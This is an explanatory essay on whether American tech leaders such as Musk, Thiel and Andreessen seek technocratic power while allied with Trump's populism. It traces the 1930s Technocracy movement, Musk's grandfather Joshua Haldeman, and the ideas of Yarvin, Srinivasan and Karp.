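# Are Tech Leaders Pursuing Technocracy, and How Does That Fit Their Populist Alliances?

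## What technocracy, populism and oligarchy mean, and how the alliance formed

Technocracy is government by people who hold authority because of their technical expertise, not because they were elected. The word combines the Greek *tekhnē* (skill) and *kratos* (power). Historians usually credit its modern meaning to William H. Smyth, an English-born American engineer who used it in the title of a 1919 series of articles, in which he argued that politics should be run scientifically. Critics now apply the word to the executives and investors behind the largest American technology companies, who they say want a society run by people like themselves.

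Many of the tech leaders accused of pursuing technocracy gave money, public support or their own working time to Donald Trump, a populist who has spent his political career attacking experts and officials. Technocrats want the public to defer to experts, whom populists accuse of cheating the public. Whether anyone can want expert rule while paying for a campaign against experts depends partly on what "technocracy" and "populism" mean, and partly on who the "tech leaders" are and what they have done since 2024.

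### Technocracy, populism and oligarchy

In the strong form of technocracy, engineers, economists, physicians and other experts make the decisions in every area of policy and justify them by evidence and efficiency. No modern state works entirely this way. In the weak form, which is common, elected politicians choose a goal and give experts the task of reaching it. Central banks are the standard example. The law requires the bank to keep prices stable and, in some countries, to keep employment high as well. Unelected economists then set the interest rate using data on inflation, jobs and growth. Voters cannot remove the bank's governors, but the legislature can change their mandate. Many public health bodies and environmental regulators work on similar terms, although some can make decisions and others can only advise.

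Defenders of delegation say it produces better results, especially when the goal is clear and progress is measurable, and protects long-term interests from the pressure of the next election. Opponents answer that few goals are that clear. Raising interest rates, for example, slows inflation but also puts some people out of work. Training in economics does not settle how many jobs lower inflation is worth, because that is a question about values. Elected politicians can take back that decision under the weak form, while under the strong form only the expert body can make it.

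Populism is politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite and claims to speak for the people's will. Most opposition parties attack an elite, but populists also claim that the people have a single will, which their movement or leader expresses. In their view, a judge or government statistician who gets in the way is obstructing the people themselves. Populism doesn't require particular policies, and populists have promised both tax cuts and wealth taxes, and both open and closed markets. A billionaire can lead a populist movement if the elite he attacks is a different one, made up of civil servants, journalists and professors.

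Oligarchy is rule, or decisive political influence, by a few very rich people. Aristotle thought wealth mattered more to the definition than number, so a regime where the rich rule because they are rich is an oligarchy however many of them there are. Oligarchy can exist alongside elections, because rich people can pay for campaigns, own the channels through which voters get their news, or control something the government cannot do without. It is hard to establish that influence is decisive. Someone who spends a fortune on candidates who lose has tried to buy influence, but it takes further evidence to show that he has it.

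Technocracy justifies power by knowledge, and populism justifies it by the people's will. Oligarchy describes who holds power. Hardly any oligarchs defend their position by citing their wealth. They are more likely to claim rare competence or present themselves as friends of ordinary people. A government can therefore be oligarchic in fact while its leaders justify it in technocratic or populist terms.

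### Three things now called technocracy

Writers on the tech industry use "technocracy" for three arrangements: rule by neutral experts, rule by the owners of technology, and rule through engineering methods and automated systems. An imaginary case shows how much they differ. A disability benefits agency rejects a claim from a warehouse worker with an injured back.

Suppose first that neutral experts run the agency. A board of physicians and statisticians wrote the medical test she failed. They hold their posts because of their training, they gain nothing from a refusal, and they publish their reasons. If she wants to fight the decision, she argues about evidence, for example that the test measures how long she can sit when her job requires lifting.

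Now suppose that the real power lies with an owner of technology. The agency's records and payments run on a private company's software. The company's founder decides which databases the software connects, which functions the agency gets and what it pays. If no rival could take over the work within a year, he has a large say in whether the agency keeps running. He doesn't need to know anything about back injuries, because his power comes from property and contracts. The worker has no dealings with him. She can complain to the ministry, which then has to negotiate with its supplier.

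In an agency run through engineering methods and automated systems, managers treat claims as a flow to optimize. A statistical model scores each file for the likelihood of error or fraud, and any score above a set threshold stops the payment. Political theorists call the fully computerized version "algocracy", or rule by algorithm. No official decided the worker's case, but someone chose the threshold, perhaps years earlier, by weighing the harm of wrong payments against the harm of wrong refusals. That was a policy choice, although the threshold looks like a technical setting. The state may own all of the code, and the engineers who wrote it may have no medical knowledge.

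These arrangements can coincide, as when a founder's company sells the agency a scoring model that physicians helped to design, but they can also conflict. A tech leader who wants the agency to replace its medical assessors with his software is seeking power as an owner and promoting automated administration, but he is weakening rule by experts, because the assessors are the experts. Evidence that he wants control over government therefore does not show that he wants technocracy. The term is clearest when it refers only to government by expertise, with separate names for rule by technology owners and rule by automated systems.

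### Who the tech leaders are

Nine people come up again and again in this debate, and in late 2026 their politics differ more than the label "tech leaders" suggests.

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX and owns the social network X, is the group's largest spender. He now says he does not belong to MAGA, the "Make America Great Again" movement around Trump. Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal, has been Trump's ally the longest of the group. He backed Trump in 2016, and JD Vance, now the vice president, once worked for his venture capital firm. *MAGA Billionaire Caught Turning on Trump in Leaked Audio* (McHardy, 2026) describes a recording, obtained by Politico, of Thiel speaking to a private audience in Nashville on October 12, 2026. In it, he said the United States should not have gone to war with Iran and repeated his support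 for the president.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed Trump in 2024. In June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named him to the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon's civilian leaders on strategy and, through it, on which technologies the military should buy. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon's board, and the old line blurs* that Andreessen's firm has billions of dollars at stake in such decisions and that his financial disclosure is not public.

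David Sacks, founder of the investment firm Craft Ventures, was Trump's White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. Reuters reported on March 26, 2026 that he was giving up the post and becoming co-chair of the president's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He stepped down because he was a special government employee, a temporary status that allows only 130 days of service, as Mitchell (2026) explains in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. In October Trump gave the czar's job and the leadership of a new White House "Super Intelligence Force" to his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, Duster (2026) reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. Sacks remains close to the administration's political side. Company filings that Hashim (2026) describes in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* list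 two Craft Ventures executives among the three directors of a pro-AI campaign group. The third appears to be a consultant who looks after Vance's donors.

Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook's parent company Meta, endorsed nobody in 2024 but now works with the administration and sits on the science council that Sacks co-chairs. He also contributed to the pact that Trump made with the AI industry on September 29, 2026. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said Zuckerberg had begun thinking about the idea at a state dinner the week before.

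Alex Karp is chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large military and intelligence contracts. He gave money for Trump's White House ballroom and adopted the president's language in calling his company "anti-woke". In November 2026, he told Politico that he was a lifelong Democrat and was willing to support one for president in 2028. Barrow (2026), in *Elon Musk backs away from Trump's MAGA brand*, treats this as part of a scramble by tech executives to rebrand themselves after the Republicans' defeat. The timing supports that reading, though Karp's donation to Joe Biden's campaign in the 2024 race lends his claim some support.

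Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, owns *The Washington Post* and stopped it from endorsing Trump's opponent, Kamala Harris, in 2024. He endorsed no one himself, and he attended Trump's inauguration. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, donated to Democrats for years. He gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and in July 2025 called himself "politically homeless". Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, supported Harris in 2024 and has publicly argued for binding rules on AI companies. He belongs on the list because critics of tech leaders' power often include him, but he was not part of the alliance with Trump.

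Commentators use "tech right" for founders and investors who moved to the political right and mostly backed Trump in 2024. The label fits Musk, Andreessen and Sacks well, and Thiel too, although he moved right much earlier. Zuckerberg and Bezos are known only to have cooperated with a president in office, as many business leaders do whoever wins.

### The alliance from 2024 to late 2026

Thiel was an exception when he spoke at the Republican convention in 2016. McHardy recounts that Thiel introduced Vance to Trump at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate, in 2021. This connection later mattered more than any other Thiel made. He then helped fund super PACs that supported Vance's 2022 Senate run. These political funds may spend without limit but may not coordinate with a candidate.

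Support for Trump among tech leaders widened in the summer of 2024. Sacks hosted a fundraiser for him in San Francisco in June. On July 13 a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, and Musk endorsed him the same day. Trump chose Vance as his running mate two days later, and within the week Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz announced their support. Musk set up a super PAC and spent more than $250 million on the election. At a Trump rally in October he joked that he was "not just MAGA" but "dark MAGA". Trump won in November, and on December 5 he named Sacks his AI and cryptocurrency czar (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*).

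After the election, companies and executives who had stayed out of the campaign reconciled with Trump. Meta and Amazon each gave $1 million to his inaugural fund, and Altman gave the same amount of his own money. Musk, Zuckerberg and Bezos had prominent seats at the inauguration on January 20, 2025. Hours later, Musk told a crowd of Trump supporters in Washington that the election had been "a fork in the road of human civilization" and thanked them for making the future of civilization safe. He spent the next four months leading the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a federal cost-cutting and data effort.

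Musk left at the end of May 2025, and on June 5 he and Trump began a public feud over Trump's spending bill and Trump's threats to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies (Scribner, 2026, *Trump backs Elon Musk in latest MAGA breakup*). Musk called for Trump's impeachment and in July announced his own political party, which he soon abandoned. The two men reconciled, and they have repeatedly fallen out and made up since. On October 8, 2026, Trump presented Musk with a National Medal of Science and called him a "national treasure" (thatnoisytrump.com, 2026, *What did Musk get from Trump?*).

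By then Musk was again funding Republican campaigns, and Barrow puts Musk's spending on Trump-aligned candidates in the 2026 midterm elections at more than $400 million. Democrats still won control of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. On November 18, Musk, who had reportedly just traveled to China with Trump, told *The New York Times* that he was not MAGA and felt "pretty foolish" about the money. Trump responded the next day by calling him a friend with "very good intentions". Two Democrats in Congress suggested that Musk could still face investigation.

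These quarrels have rarely ended the working relationship. In March 2026, Sacks called for the United States to "declare victory and get out" of the Iran war, and he moved to the science council the same month. Thiel condemned the war but continued to support the president. Musk's renunciation of MAGA may last longer, though he has left and returned before.

Observers draw three conflicting conclusions from this record. Some think that tech leaders do seek technocratic power and have used a populist movement to enter government. Others argue that the alliance rules out technocracy, because nobody can build a government of experts with voters and politicians who despise experts. A third group sees populism as a cover that directs public anger at officials and professors while wealth and control pass to a small number of owners.

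## The technocracy movement of the 1930s and the comparison with Musk

In the 1930s an organized movement in the United States and Canada campaigned for technocracy, and Elon Musk's grandfather was one of its Canadian leaders. Critics of today's tech leaders often mention this connection, as *Technocracy 2.0* (The Brooklyn Rail, 2026) does. The movement described the society it wanted in enough detail to check how much of its program Musk shares.

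### From Veblen's engineers to Technocracy Incorporated

Many of the movement's ideas came from the economist Thorstein Veblen. In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), he argued that engineers already ran American industry day to day, while owners and financiers limited output to the level that was most profitable for them. He outlined an alternative he called a "soviet of technicians", after the Russian word for a council. A small executive body of engineers, advised by economists, would allocate energy, materials and labor among the main industries and control transport and distribution.

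The plan depended on abolishing "absentee ownership". Veblen defined this so broadly that even an owner who worked in his own factory counted as absentee if he employed anyone else there. All company shares would become void. The new directorate would also bar people with business training from responsible posts, because Veblen thought they could judge production only by its profits.

He believed that engineers could force the change by going on strike, since industry would stop within weeks without them. But he did not expect them to try. Most were content as employees, and the public saw technicians as "over-specialized cranks" who needed businessmen to supervise them. He wrote that absentee ownership was secure for now.

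Howard Scott turned these ideas into a movement. Around 1920 he led a New York group called the Technical Alliance. Veblen provided its original impetus and many of its ideas, according to Adair (1970), in *The Technocrats 1919-1967*. Scott called himself an engineer, but Lorinc (2025), in *Doctor Strange*, reports that his only training was a few years of work for chemical companies in Alabama. The Alliance soon broke up, but in 1932 Scott resumed its main project, a survey of North American energy use, at Columbia University. Its conclusions were that machines were putting people out of work and that the system of money and prices caused poverty amid plenty.

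The movement was well timed. By the estimates Adair cites, the number of unemployed Americans rose from at most 4 million in March 1930 to at least 13.5 million three years later. *The Last Utopians* (Argyle, 2018) recounts that about twenty books on technocracy came out within a year. *The New York Times* alone ran more than 100 stories on the movement between November 1932 and March 1933. Its supporters soon split into factions, and in 1933 Scott founded the one that lasted, Technocracy Incorporated. Its members wore gray suits, drove gray cars and saluted him when he entered a room.

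Public interest collapsed almost as fast as it had grown. The historian Jill Lepore mainly credits Franklin Roosevelt, who took office in March 1933 and began the New Deal, his program of public works, relief and regulation. William Akin, who wrote the standard history of the movement, blames its failure to work out how to gain power. Adair's research supports Akin. He compares the technocrats to religious groups that await the end of the world, because members who thought the price system was about to collapse had little reason to help bring it down. In October 1939 Scott told an audience in Winnipeg that the collapse would come within four years. A war economy and then a long boom followed instead. Technocracy Incorporated could still fill a hall with 5,000 people in Vancouver in 1947, but it declined steadily after that.

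### How the technate would have worked

Technocracy Incorporated's *Technocracy Study Course* (1934), a manual largely credited to the geophysicist M. King Hubbert, explains the program, starting with wages. In the past, producing more goods took more labor, so hourly pay gave people enough money to buy what they made. Machines allowed output to rise while working hours fell, so wages no longer bought everything the factories could produce. The technocrats thought prices made matters worse because they depend on scarcity. When goods became abundant, prices fell and owners cut production. The technocrats therefore wanted to abolish prices, wages and money.

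They also wanted to abolish elected government. The United States, Canada, Mexico and Central America would merge into a single "technate". Each major industry or public service, such as textiles or education, would become one of 50 to 100 "functional sequences", where superiors would appoint and promote staff for their technical ability. The manual's model was the Bell telephone system, without its shareholders and financial directors. The heads of the sequences would sit on a "Continental Control" of about 100 people, who would choose a Continental Director from among themselves and could overrule or remove him only by a two-thirds vote. The manual dismissed democracy and human equality as no help in designing such a system.

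Planners would replace prices with a measure of the energy used to make each product. Unlike prices, which can rise with demand, this measure would change only if the production process did. Every two years the Continental Control would decide how much energy the continent could use. It would set aside what public services and new construction needed, then divide the rest equally among all adults, whatever their job or sex.

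The numbers in this example are invented, except for the daily allowance, which the manual uses as an illustration. A technate of 1,000 adults can use 100 billion kilocalories over two years. Roads, schools, hospitals, new factories and the care of children take 27 billion. The remaining 73 billion gives each adult 73 million, or 100,000 a day, about forty times the energy in a person's food. If making a jacket takes 50,000 kilocalories, a woman who buys one has 72,950,000 left. If engineers halve the energy needed to make a jacket, her next one takes 25,000 from her allowance. If she has used 60 million when the two years end, the other 13 million lapse and she receives a new allowance. If everyone consumes as little as she does, the factories produce less and the unused coal stays in the ground.

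People would spend their allowance through "energy certificates", which worked rather like personal checks. Only the named holder could use a certificate, so nobody could steal, lend or give away purchasing power. The shop canceled the certificate and gained nothing from it, so no seller could grow rich. Unspent allowances would expire, because savings would let people later buy more than the planners had prepared for. The *Study Course* held that nobody would need savings, since people would work only from age 25 to 45 and receive the full allowance until they died. *The Energy Certificate* (Fezer, 1938), a pamphlet for the movement, adds that individuals would own only their clothes and personal implements. They would rent cars, for instance, paying by time and distance.

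The planners would also learn from each canceled certificate what the holder had bought, along with the holder's sex, age group, region and job. This information would all go to one headquarters, which the *Study Course* compares to the control panel of a power plant.

Planners using energy accounting would still have to make value judgments. In the example, the 27 billion kilocalories for public needs reflect a choice between hospitals and jackets, which is as much a question of values as a central bank's choice between inflation and jobs. Energy is also a poor basis for pricing human work. Fezer leaves human effort out of the calculation because it makes up less than 2 percent of the energy used. A lesson from a great violinist would therefore cost the same as one from a beginner, and the planners would need some other way to decide who got it. According to Adair, the fundamental failure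 of technocratic thought was that technocrats hardly ever asked whom technical knowledge should serve.

### Joshua Haldeman

Musk's maternal grandfather grew up in Saskatchewan and trained as a chiropractor. During the drought and Depression, a bank foreclosed on his family's farm. In 1934 he chaired a local association of the Co-operative Commonwealth Federation, a left-wing party popular with farmers. Two years later he left the party for Technocracy Incorporated and became the movement's research director in Saskatchewan.

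Canada banned the organization as subversive in June 1940. Prime Minister Mackenzie King told Parliament that one of its aims was to overthrow the government by force, though Argyle says nobody produced evidence that it had advocated violence. Haldeman protested in a newspaper advertisement, and the police arrested him. Accounts of the case differ. Argyle says a court acquitted him. Lorinc says he was convicted in Regina but apparently never went to prison. Lepore says he was arrested in Vancouver and sentenced to a fine or two months in jail.

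Haldeman quit the technocracy movement after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 and the movement's American leaders declared their support for the Soviets. He accused his former colleagues of conspiring against the British Empire. He then joined Social Credit, a conservative populist party whose leaders blamed Jewish financiers for western Canada's troubles, and became its national chairman. In 1950 he moved to South Africa, where he defended apartheid and wrote tracts about an international conspiracy.

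Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk describes Haldeman as having "quirky conservative populist views", a phrase Benton (2023) quotes in an account of Haldeman's life in *The Atlantic*. Within about ten years, Haldeman had belonged to a left-wing party, a movement for expert rule and a right-wing populist party. All three promised relief to people who, like him, had suffered in the Depression, and his dislike of banks would have fitted any of them. His career shows that the same person can be drawn to populism and technocracy at different times, though he never had to make them work together.

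### How far the comparison with Musk holds

Lepore (2025) made the best-known comparison in *The Failed Ideas That Drive Elon Musk*, an essay published in *The New York Times* on April 4, while Musk was still running DOGE. She argues that little of what Musk proposes is new and that many of his political and economic ideas resemble those of his grandfather, Haldeman. Scott wanted to close overlapping agencies and thought the country could do without 90 percent of its courts. Haldeman called for a "watchdog financial agency" to fight government waste. He wrote that "we don't need banks, bandits or bastards", and Musk founded an online finance company, X.com, to transform banking. Haldeman believed that newspapers and professors were subjecting the West to "mass mind conditioning", while Musk complains of a "woke mind virus". Technocrats planned to replace names with numbers (one called himself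 1x1809x56), and Musk has a son named X Æ A-12.

Some of these parallels are much weaker than others. A child's odd name is weak evidence of anyone's theory of government. Haldeman made his remarks about mind conditioning and a financial watchdog in South Africa, long after he had turned against Technocracy Incorporated, so at most they connect Musk to his grandfather and not to the movement. Haldeman wanted no banks, while Musk wanted to own a better one. Musk and the technocrats also had opposite aims in cutting government. The technocrats would have closed agencies because a single organization was going to run every farm, factory and hospital on the continent, whereas Musk cut federal agencies and left private companies, including his own, in private hands.

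The comparison fails most clearly on ownership. Under Veblen's plan, Musk would lose his shares in Tesla and SpaceX. Working at both companies would not exempt him, because he also employs other people there. As a businessman, he could not hold a responsible post either. In the technate, he would receive the same energy allowance as a janitor and could not save any of it. The technocrats banned saving for political as well as economic reasons. The *Study Course* warned that if people could accumulate money, the most successful would eventually "buy a controlling interest in the social mechanism itself". Critics of today's tech leaders fear much the same thing, and by the movement's own standards Musk is an example of the problem that technocracy was supposed to solve.

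It is also unclear whether Haldeman influenced his grandson. Musk was a toddler when Haldeman died, and when he spoke to Isaacson about him, he praised his appetite for adventure: "Risk energized him." Lepore has some evidence that the family also remembered Haldeman's politics. Musk stayed with relatives in Saskatchewan after he moved to Canada in 1989, and not long afterward his uncle published an article that described Haldeman as a political economist of "national and international stature". Musk may well have heard about technocracy from his family, but that does not show that he took his ideas from it, since many engineers with no technocrats in the family also believe that people like them could run the government better.

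Lepore mostly describes a resemblance between Musk's ideas and technocracy, which is easier to defend than a claim of influence. Others have been less careful. The summary of an interview with her in The Nation's *Harvard Takes a Stand; plus Musk and the Technocrats* (2025) says Musk's ideas "seem to come from" his grandfather, Haldeman. It also calls Haldeman a founder of the movement, although he joined three years after Scott set up Technocracy Incorporated.

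Musk and the technocrats still resemble each other in treating government as a machine that engineers could repair if politicians and officials got out of the way. Musk sent young programmers into federal agencies, and Lepore describes them as dreaming of replacing civil servants with large language models. DOGE's efforts to gather government data also recall the technocrats' plan to run a continent from one control panel. Both have shown little respect for the results of elected politics. The technocrats wanted to end elections, and Musk tried to dismantle programs that elected governments had built since the New Deal.

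Unlike the technocrats, Musk had a way to get into government. Scott admitted that his movement had "no theory for the assumption of power". Musk paid for a populist's election campaign and then accepted a job from the winner. Veblen might not have been surprised that this worked better. He wrote in 1921 that Americans would not trust technicians with power but had a "massive, profound, and alert" deference to businessmen. Scott asked for power as an engineer with doubtful credentials, and the public lost interest within months, whereas Musk came to Washington as the owner of some of the world's most valuable companies.

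## The case that tech leaders want technocratic power

Critics who accuse today's tech leaders of technocracy mean that they want to make public decisions themselves, beyond voters' control, not that they want Howard Scott's technate. These critics point out that several of the industry's richest men have said that democracy works badly, or that people who build companies have more foresight than voters, officials and professors. The same men own rockets, satellites, databases and AI systems that governments would struggle to replace. Critics conclude that the alliance with Trump gave these men a way to gain that control.

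A founder who does not want to abolish elections could still make them matter less, if decisions that a legislature used to make came to depend on software and contracts that the next legislature could not easily change. Most of these critics, though, write about rule by technology owners or automated systems and say little about rule by experts.

### Ideology, business model or fusion with the state

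In *The Despots of Silicon Valley*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, Adrienne LaFrance (2024) called the industry's ruling outlook "authoritarian technocracy". People who hold it, she wrote, think that technological progress is always good, that anyone who can build something should, and that nobody should constrain their power. This outlook relies largely on the belief that technology is inevitable. Altman told one of her colleagues that in a properly functioning world governments would develop artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks), but OpenAI carried on developing it anyway. People who think a technology will arrive regardless have little reason to ask the public about it, because they would expect a vote against it to change only who builds it.

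LaFrance wrote before most of the tech leaders had allied themselves with Trump. She thought the main dangers were "not at this point political", at least in the traditional sense, and worried more about a few people setting the rules of online life. She identifies an attitude that could lead someone to seek political power, but her essay is not evidence that anyone planned to.

The journalist Gil Durán goes further. At an event transcribed by Hendrix (2026) in *Gil Durán Maps the Rise of the 'Nerd Reich'*, he said his book *The Nerd Reich* (2026) was about "a cult of apocalyptic billionaires". In his account, they believe they are destined to use cryptocurrency and AI to end democracy and countries such as the United States. He tells much of the story through the men's own manifestos and podcasts, which are good evidence of what each of them thinks. But separate quotations cannot establish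 the shared purpose that a cult needs, particularly among rivals such as Musk and Altman, who have fought each other in court.

The historian Quinn Slobodian and the technology writer Ben Tarnoff pay more attention to what tech leaders sell. They modeled the title of their book *Muskism* (2026) on "Fordism", commentators' 1920s term for the social order they saw emerging in Henry Ford's factories. In a podcast conversation, *Elon Musk Is Reinventing Capitalism* (Bateman, Tarnoff and Slobodian, 2026), Tarnoff defines Muskism as "the promise of sovereignty through technology". Musk offers countries and individuals self-reliance if they use his infrastructure, but the more they use it, the more they depend on him.

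Slobodian argues in Gultasli's interview *Prof. Slobodian* that the industry's politics have followed its products. In the 1990s, internet companies built online shops and payment systems that seemed to exist outside any country, so their founders could plausibly call themselves libertarians. The social media companies of the 2000s made their money from advertising and needed little from government except to be left alone. Military hardware and AI changed this, because governments buy the products and control the land, permits and regulations that the companies need. Libertarianism is hard to reconcile with having the government as a main customer, and Slobodian thinks tech leaders responded by trying to become part of the state instead of escaping it.

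Slobodian and Tarnoff also attribute an engineering mindset to Musk. Slobodian says Musk sees society as a network to engineer for the best output, and treats democracy as "yesterday's problem". Slobodian thinks that anyone who runs a society like a factory floor will produce inhumane results, whatever the goal. Their host, Jon Bateman, objected that a left-wing president facing a hostile Congress might want the same tools, and that DOGE was plausible because so many people find government ineffective. Tarnoff also sees the engineering mindset in the "abundance" movement, whose mostly liberal supporters want government to build more and faster. If he is right, the mindset is common among tech leaders who never supported Trump, so it cannot explain why others did.

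The historian Janis Mimura compares the present with wartime Japan. Her book *Planning for Empire* (2011) is about Japan's "reform bureaucrats", officials such as Kishi Nobusuke who directed industry in the puppet state of Manchukuo in the 1930s and later in Tokyo. They worked with the army and wanted trained managers to plan production, while private owners kept their property but lost much of their control over it. Mimura calls this techno-fascism, and she discussed the American parallel in *The New Yorker* in 2025, while Musk was sending engineers into federal agencies. Her comparison highlights the merging of technical, corporate and state authority. It is weaker on who was in charge, because Kishi was a career official with power over business owners, which fits the definition of technocracy quite well, and Musk was himself a business owner when he was directing officials.

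These critics need different kinds of evidence. LaFrance and Durán have to show what tech leaders believe, which the leaders' own writings can help establish. Slobodian and Tarnoff have to show that governments depend on the companies. Mimura's comparison depends on what happened when technologists took over government work, and DOGE is the main test of that.

### Thiel: from escape to influence

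Critics often quote a sentence from Thiel's 2009 essay *The Education of a Libertarian*, in the libertarian journal *Cato Unbound*: "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." He largely meant economic freedom. Capitalism, he wrote, "is not that popular with the crowd", and governments had responded to the financial crisis with more debt and intervention. He added that since 1920 the growth in welfare recipients and the extension of the vote to women had made "capitalist democracy" a contradiction in terms.

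Thiel wanted "an escape from politics in all its forms" and did not call for somebody better to govern. He suggested looking for that escape on the internet, in outer space and in new settlements on the ocean, which their promoters call seasteads. Settlers would presumably choose their rulers by choosing where to live. Thiel did not discuss who would own a seastead or settle its disputes, although people living in the middle of the ocean would depend heavily on the owner of their platform.

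The remark about women caused an outcry, and Thiel replied in *Your Suffrage Isn't in Danger. Your Other Rights Are* (2009). He called the idea of taking away women's votes absurd and said that no class of people should lose the vote, but he also wrote, "I have little hope that voting will make things better." The two texts show that he distrusted democracy and wanted to avoid it, but he did not propose technocracy in either of them.

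Thiel's earlier essay "The Straussian Moment," written for a 2004 conference at Stanford, comes closer to a theory of rule by a few. *Our Straussian Techocracy* (*Liberties*, 2026) analyzes it at length. Thiel argued that the Enlightenment had kept the peace in Europe by setting aside questions about religion and human nature, and that the attacks of September 11, 2001 showed that other people would still kill and die over them. If the West fought back with the same conviction, it might survive but lose its identity. Thiel took a middle course from the philosopher Leo Strauss, who thought that a decent society does whatever survival requires and hides the worst of it. The public would keep believing in its ideals while its leaders privately knew when to ignore them. *Liberties* points out that many governments already behave this way. Thiel ended by advising statesmen to choose peace in every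 close case. The few leaders he had in mind were these statesmen, who have no special claim to technical knowledge.

In Thiel's later work, the exceptional person is the founder of a company. Ibled (2025), in *'Founder as Victim, Founder as God'*, studied almost twenty years of Thiel's and Musk's books, talks and posts, and argues that both men present the founder as the natural ruler of a post-democratic society. In *Zero to One* (2014), for example, Thiel writes that people who create new technologies "rewrite the plan of the world". On this view, founders deserve to rule because of what they have made. This resembles the technocrats' faith in engineers, but founders prove themselves by building successful companies, so their claim to rule is hard to separate from one based on ownership.

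Thiel's conduct has changed more than his stated opinions. In a 2009 essay, he advised libertarians to put their energy into something other than politics. By 2016 he was backing Trump, and in 2022 he funded the Senate campaigns of Vance and another former colleague, Blake Masters. González (2026) notes in *Peter Thiel, the tech oligarch who believes in the Antichrist* that Palantir, which Thiel co-founded, has contracts with governments around the world. The 2009 essay is therefore a poor guide to his present strategy. It is harder to tell whether he has regained any hope in voting, since he may fund campaigns because he believes in elections or because he wants influence over the winners.

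### Yarvin and Srinivasan: countries as companies

Curtis Yarvin, a software engineer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug, has proposed a much more complete system. *Patchwork* (Yarvin, 2008) proposes replacing existing countries with tens or hundreds of thousands of tiny ones, each "governed by its own joint-stock corporation without regard to the residents' opinions" (quoted in Drop Site News). Shareholders elect a board, which appoints a chief executive with the powers of a monarch. Residents have no vote, but they can leave, and the company loses money when they do, so it has a reason to treat them well.

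A chief executive with an army could ignore his board. To prevent this, Yarvin proposed a "cryptographic command chain" in a 2009 comment on the economics website Econlib, in which weapons would ultimately respond only to the shareholders. If a board dismissed its chief executive and he refused to leave, the shareholders' representatives would withdraw his codes and his soldiers' guns would stop working. One objection, made in an article in Compact, is that this monarch is really an employee, and that his shareholders would vote more often than the citizens of any democracy, so the company might change direction every year. Yarvin's scheme gives owners the right to rule, and experts have a role only if the owners hire them.

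Yarvin has since softened his language. In 2012 he was calling for the government to "Retire All Government Employees" and for a national CEO, or "what's called a dictator", a term he now tends to avoid. Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out* accuses him of also abandoning the conditions under which he once thought autocracy could work, since he now tells people not to worry about Trump, who has met none of them. Yet according to The Spokesman-Review, Yarvin found the early actions of Trump's second administration too provocative.

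Observers disagree about how much Yarvin matters to tech leaders. Julia Black of *The Information* reported in 2024 that Andreessen Horowitz and Thiel's Founders Fund had invested in his work, and Thiel, Andreessen and Vance have cited him with approval. The journalist Max Read thinks people exaggerate his influence. American conservatives were attacking bureaucrats long before Yarvin did, so a plan to cut the civil service need not have come from him. Read suspects that Thiel already wanted power and found some intellectual cover for it in Yarvin. Yarvin himself told *The New York Times* that his friendship with Vance was "definitely overstated" and that his ideas spread mostly through young staffers who spend their lives online. The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin's Cranky Yearnings* gives him more credit, saying he helped create a "permission structure" that let tech investors endorse Trump.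 This account and Read's largely agree, because a writer can make a choice respectable without being the reason for it. *Patchwork* is therefore weak evidence of what Thiel or Vance wants.

Balaji Srinivasan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, describes a gentler way out in *The Network State* (2022). A founder gathers an online community around a shared moral idea, and its members learn to act together and build an economy using cryptocurrency. They pool their money to buy land in many places, link the sites over the internet and publish a count of their population, income and property. When the numbers are large enough, they ask existing governments to recognize them as a country. The founder's right to lead comes from the consent of members, who chose to join and can leave.

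Srinivasan still promotes the idea, and in 2024 he opened a school near Singapore for people who want to build such communities. The Ideas Letter's *The New Legislators of Silicon Valley* mocks the plan as "blockchain fiefdoms" with pay-per-view police. The plan's more serious weakness is its last step, since a network state needs recognition from the governments it hopes to leave behind. Srinivasan seems aware of the difficulty. In his book, he calls the network "the next Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for a power strong enough to keep order, but he concedes in a later heading that the state "is still a Leviathan".

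### Karp and the defense of the West

In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Karp and his Palantir colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue that engineers should return to serving the state rather than leave it. During the Cold War, they write, scientists saw national projects as a natural part of their work. In their account, the protest movements of the 1960s and 1970s drove the government and the tech industry apart, and talented people ended up making food delivery apps. Karp and Zamiska want them to build weapons and policing tools instead. They accuse opponents of facial recognition and police drones of protecting their own moral comfort at the expense of other people's safety.

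Elected politicians would still govern in this republic, with companies like Palantir as their partners. This is closer to the weak form of technocracy than anything Thiel or Yarvin has proposed, but the specialists would be selling their work at a profit, and Karp also has strong views on the goals it should serve. He justifies the partnership as a matter of national survival. If he is right that America must have these weapons because its enemies will build them whatever Americans think of them, voters have little left to decide.

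Liberties finds the history unconvincing, since every big tech company works with the government and together they hold military contracts worth tens of billions of dollars. It also asks what "the West" would still stand for if it had to abandon its ideals to survive. Karp has shown no sign of retreating from the book's position. While praising recent American operations in Venezuela and Iran, he mocked "intellectual friends" who wondered whether a system based on law and equality might be better.

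### How Musk would govern Mars

Musk's best-known remark on government in space seems to endorse technocracy, but he has recommended something very different whenever he has discussed the subject at more length. In June 2019 he tweeted, "Accelerating Starship development to build the Martian Technocracy." *Elon Musk on Twitter* (Bomey, 2019) describes the tweet as one of a series of cryptic posts, and Musk soon followed it with a meme.

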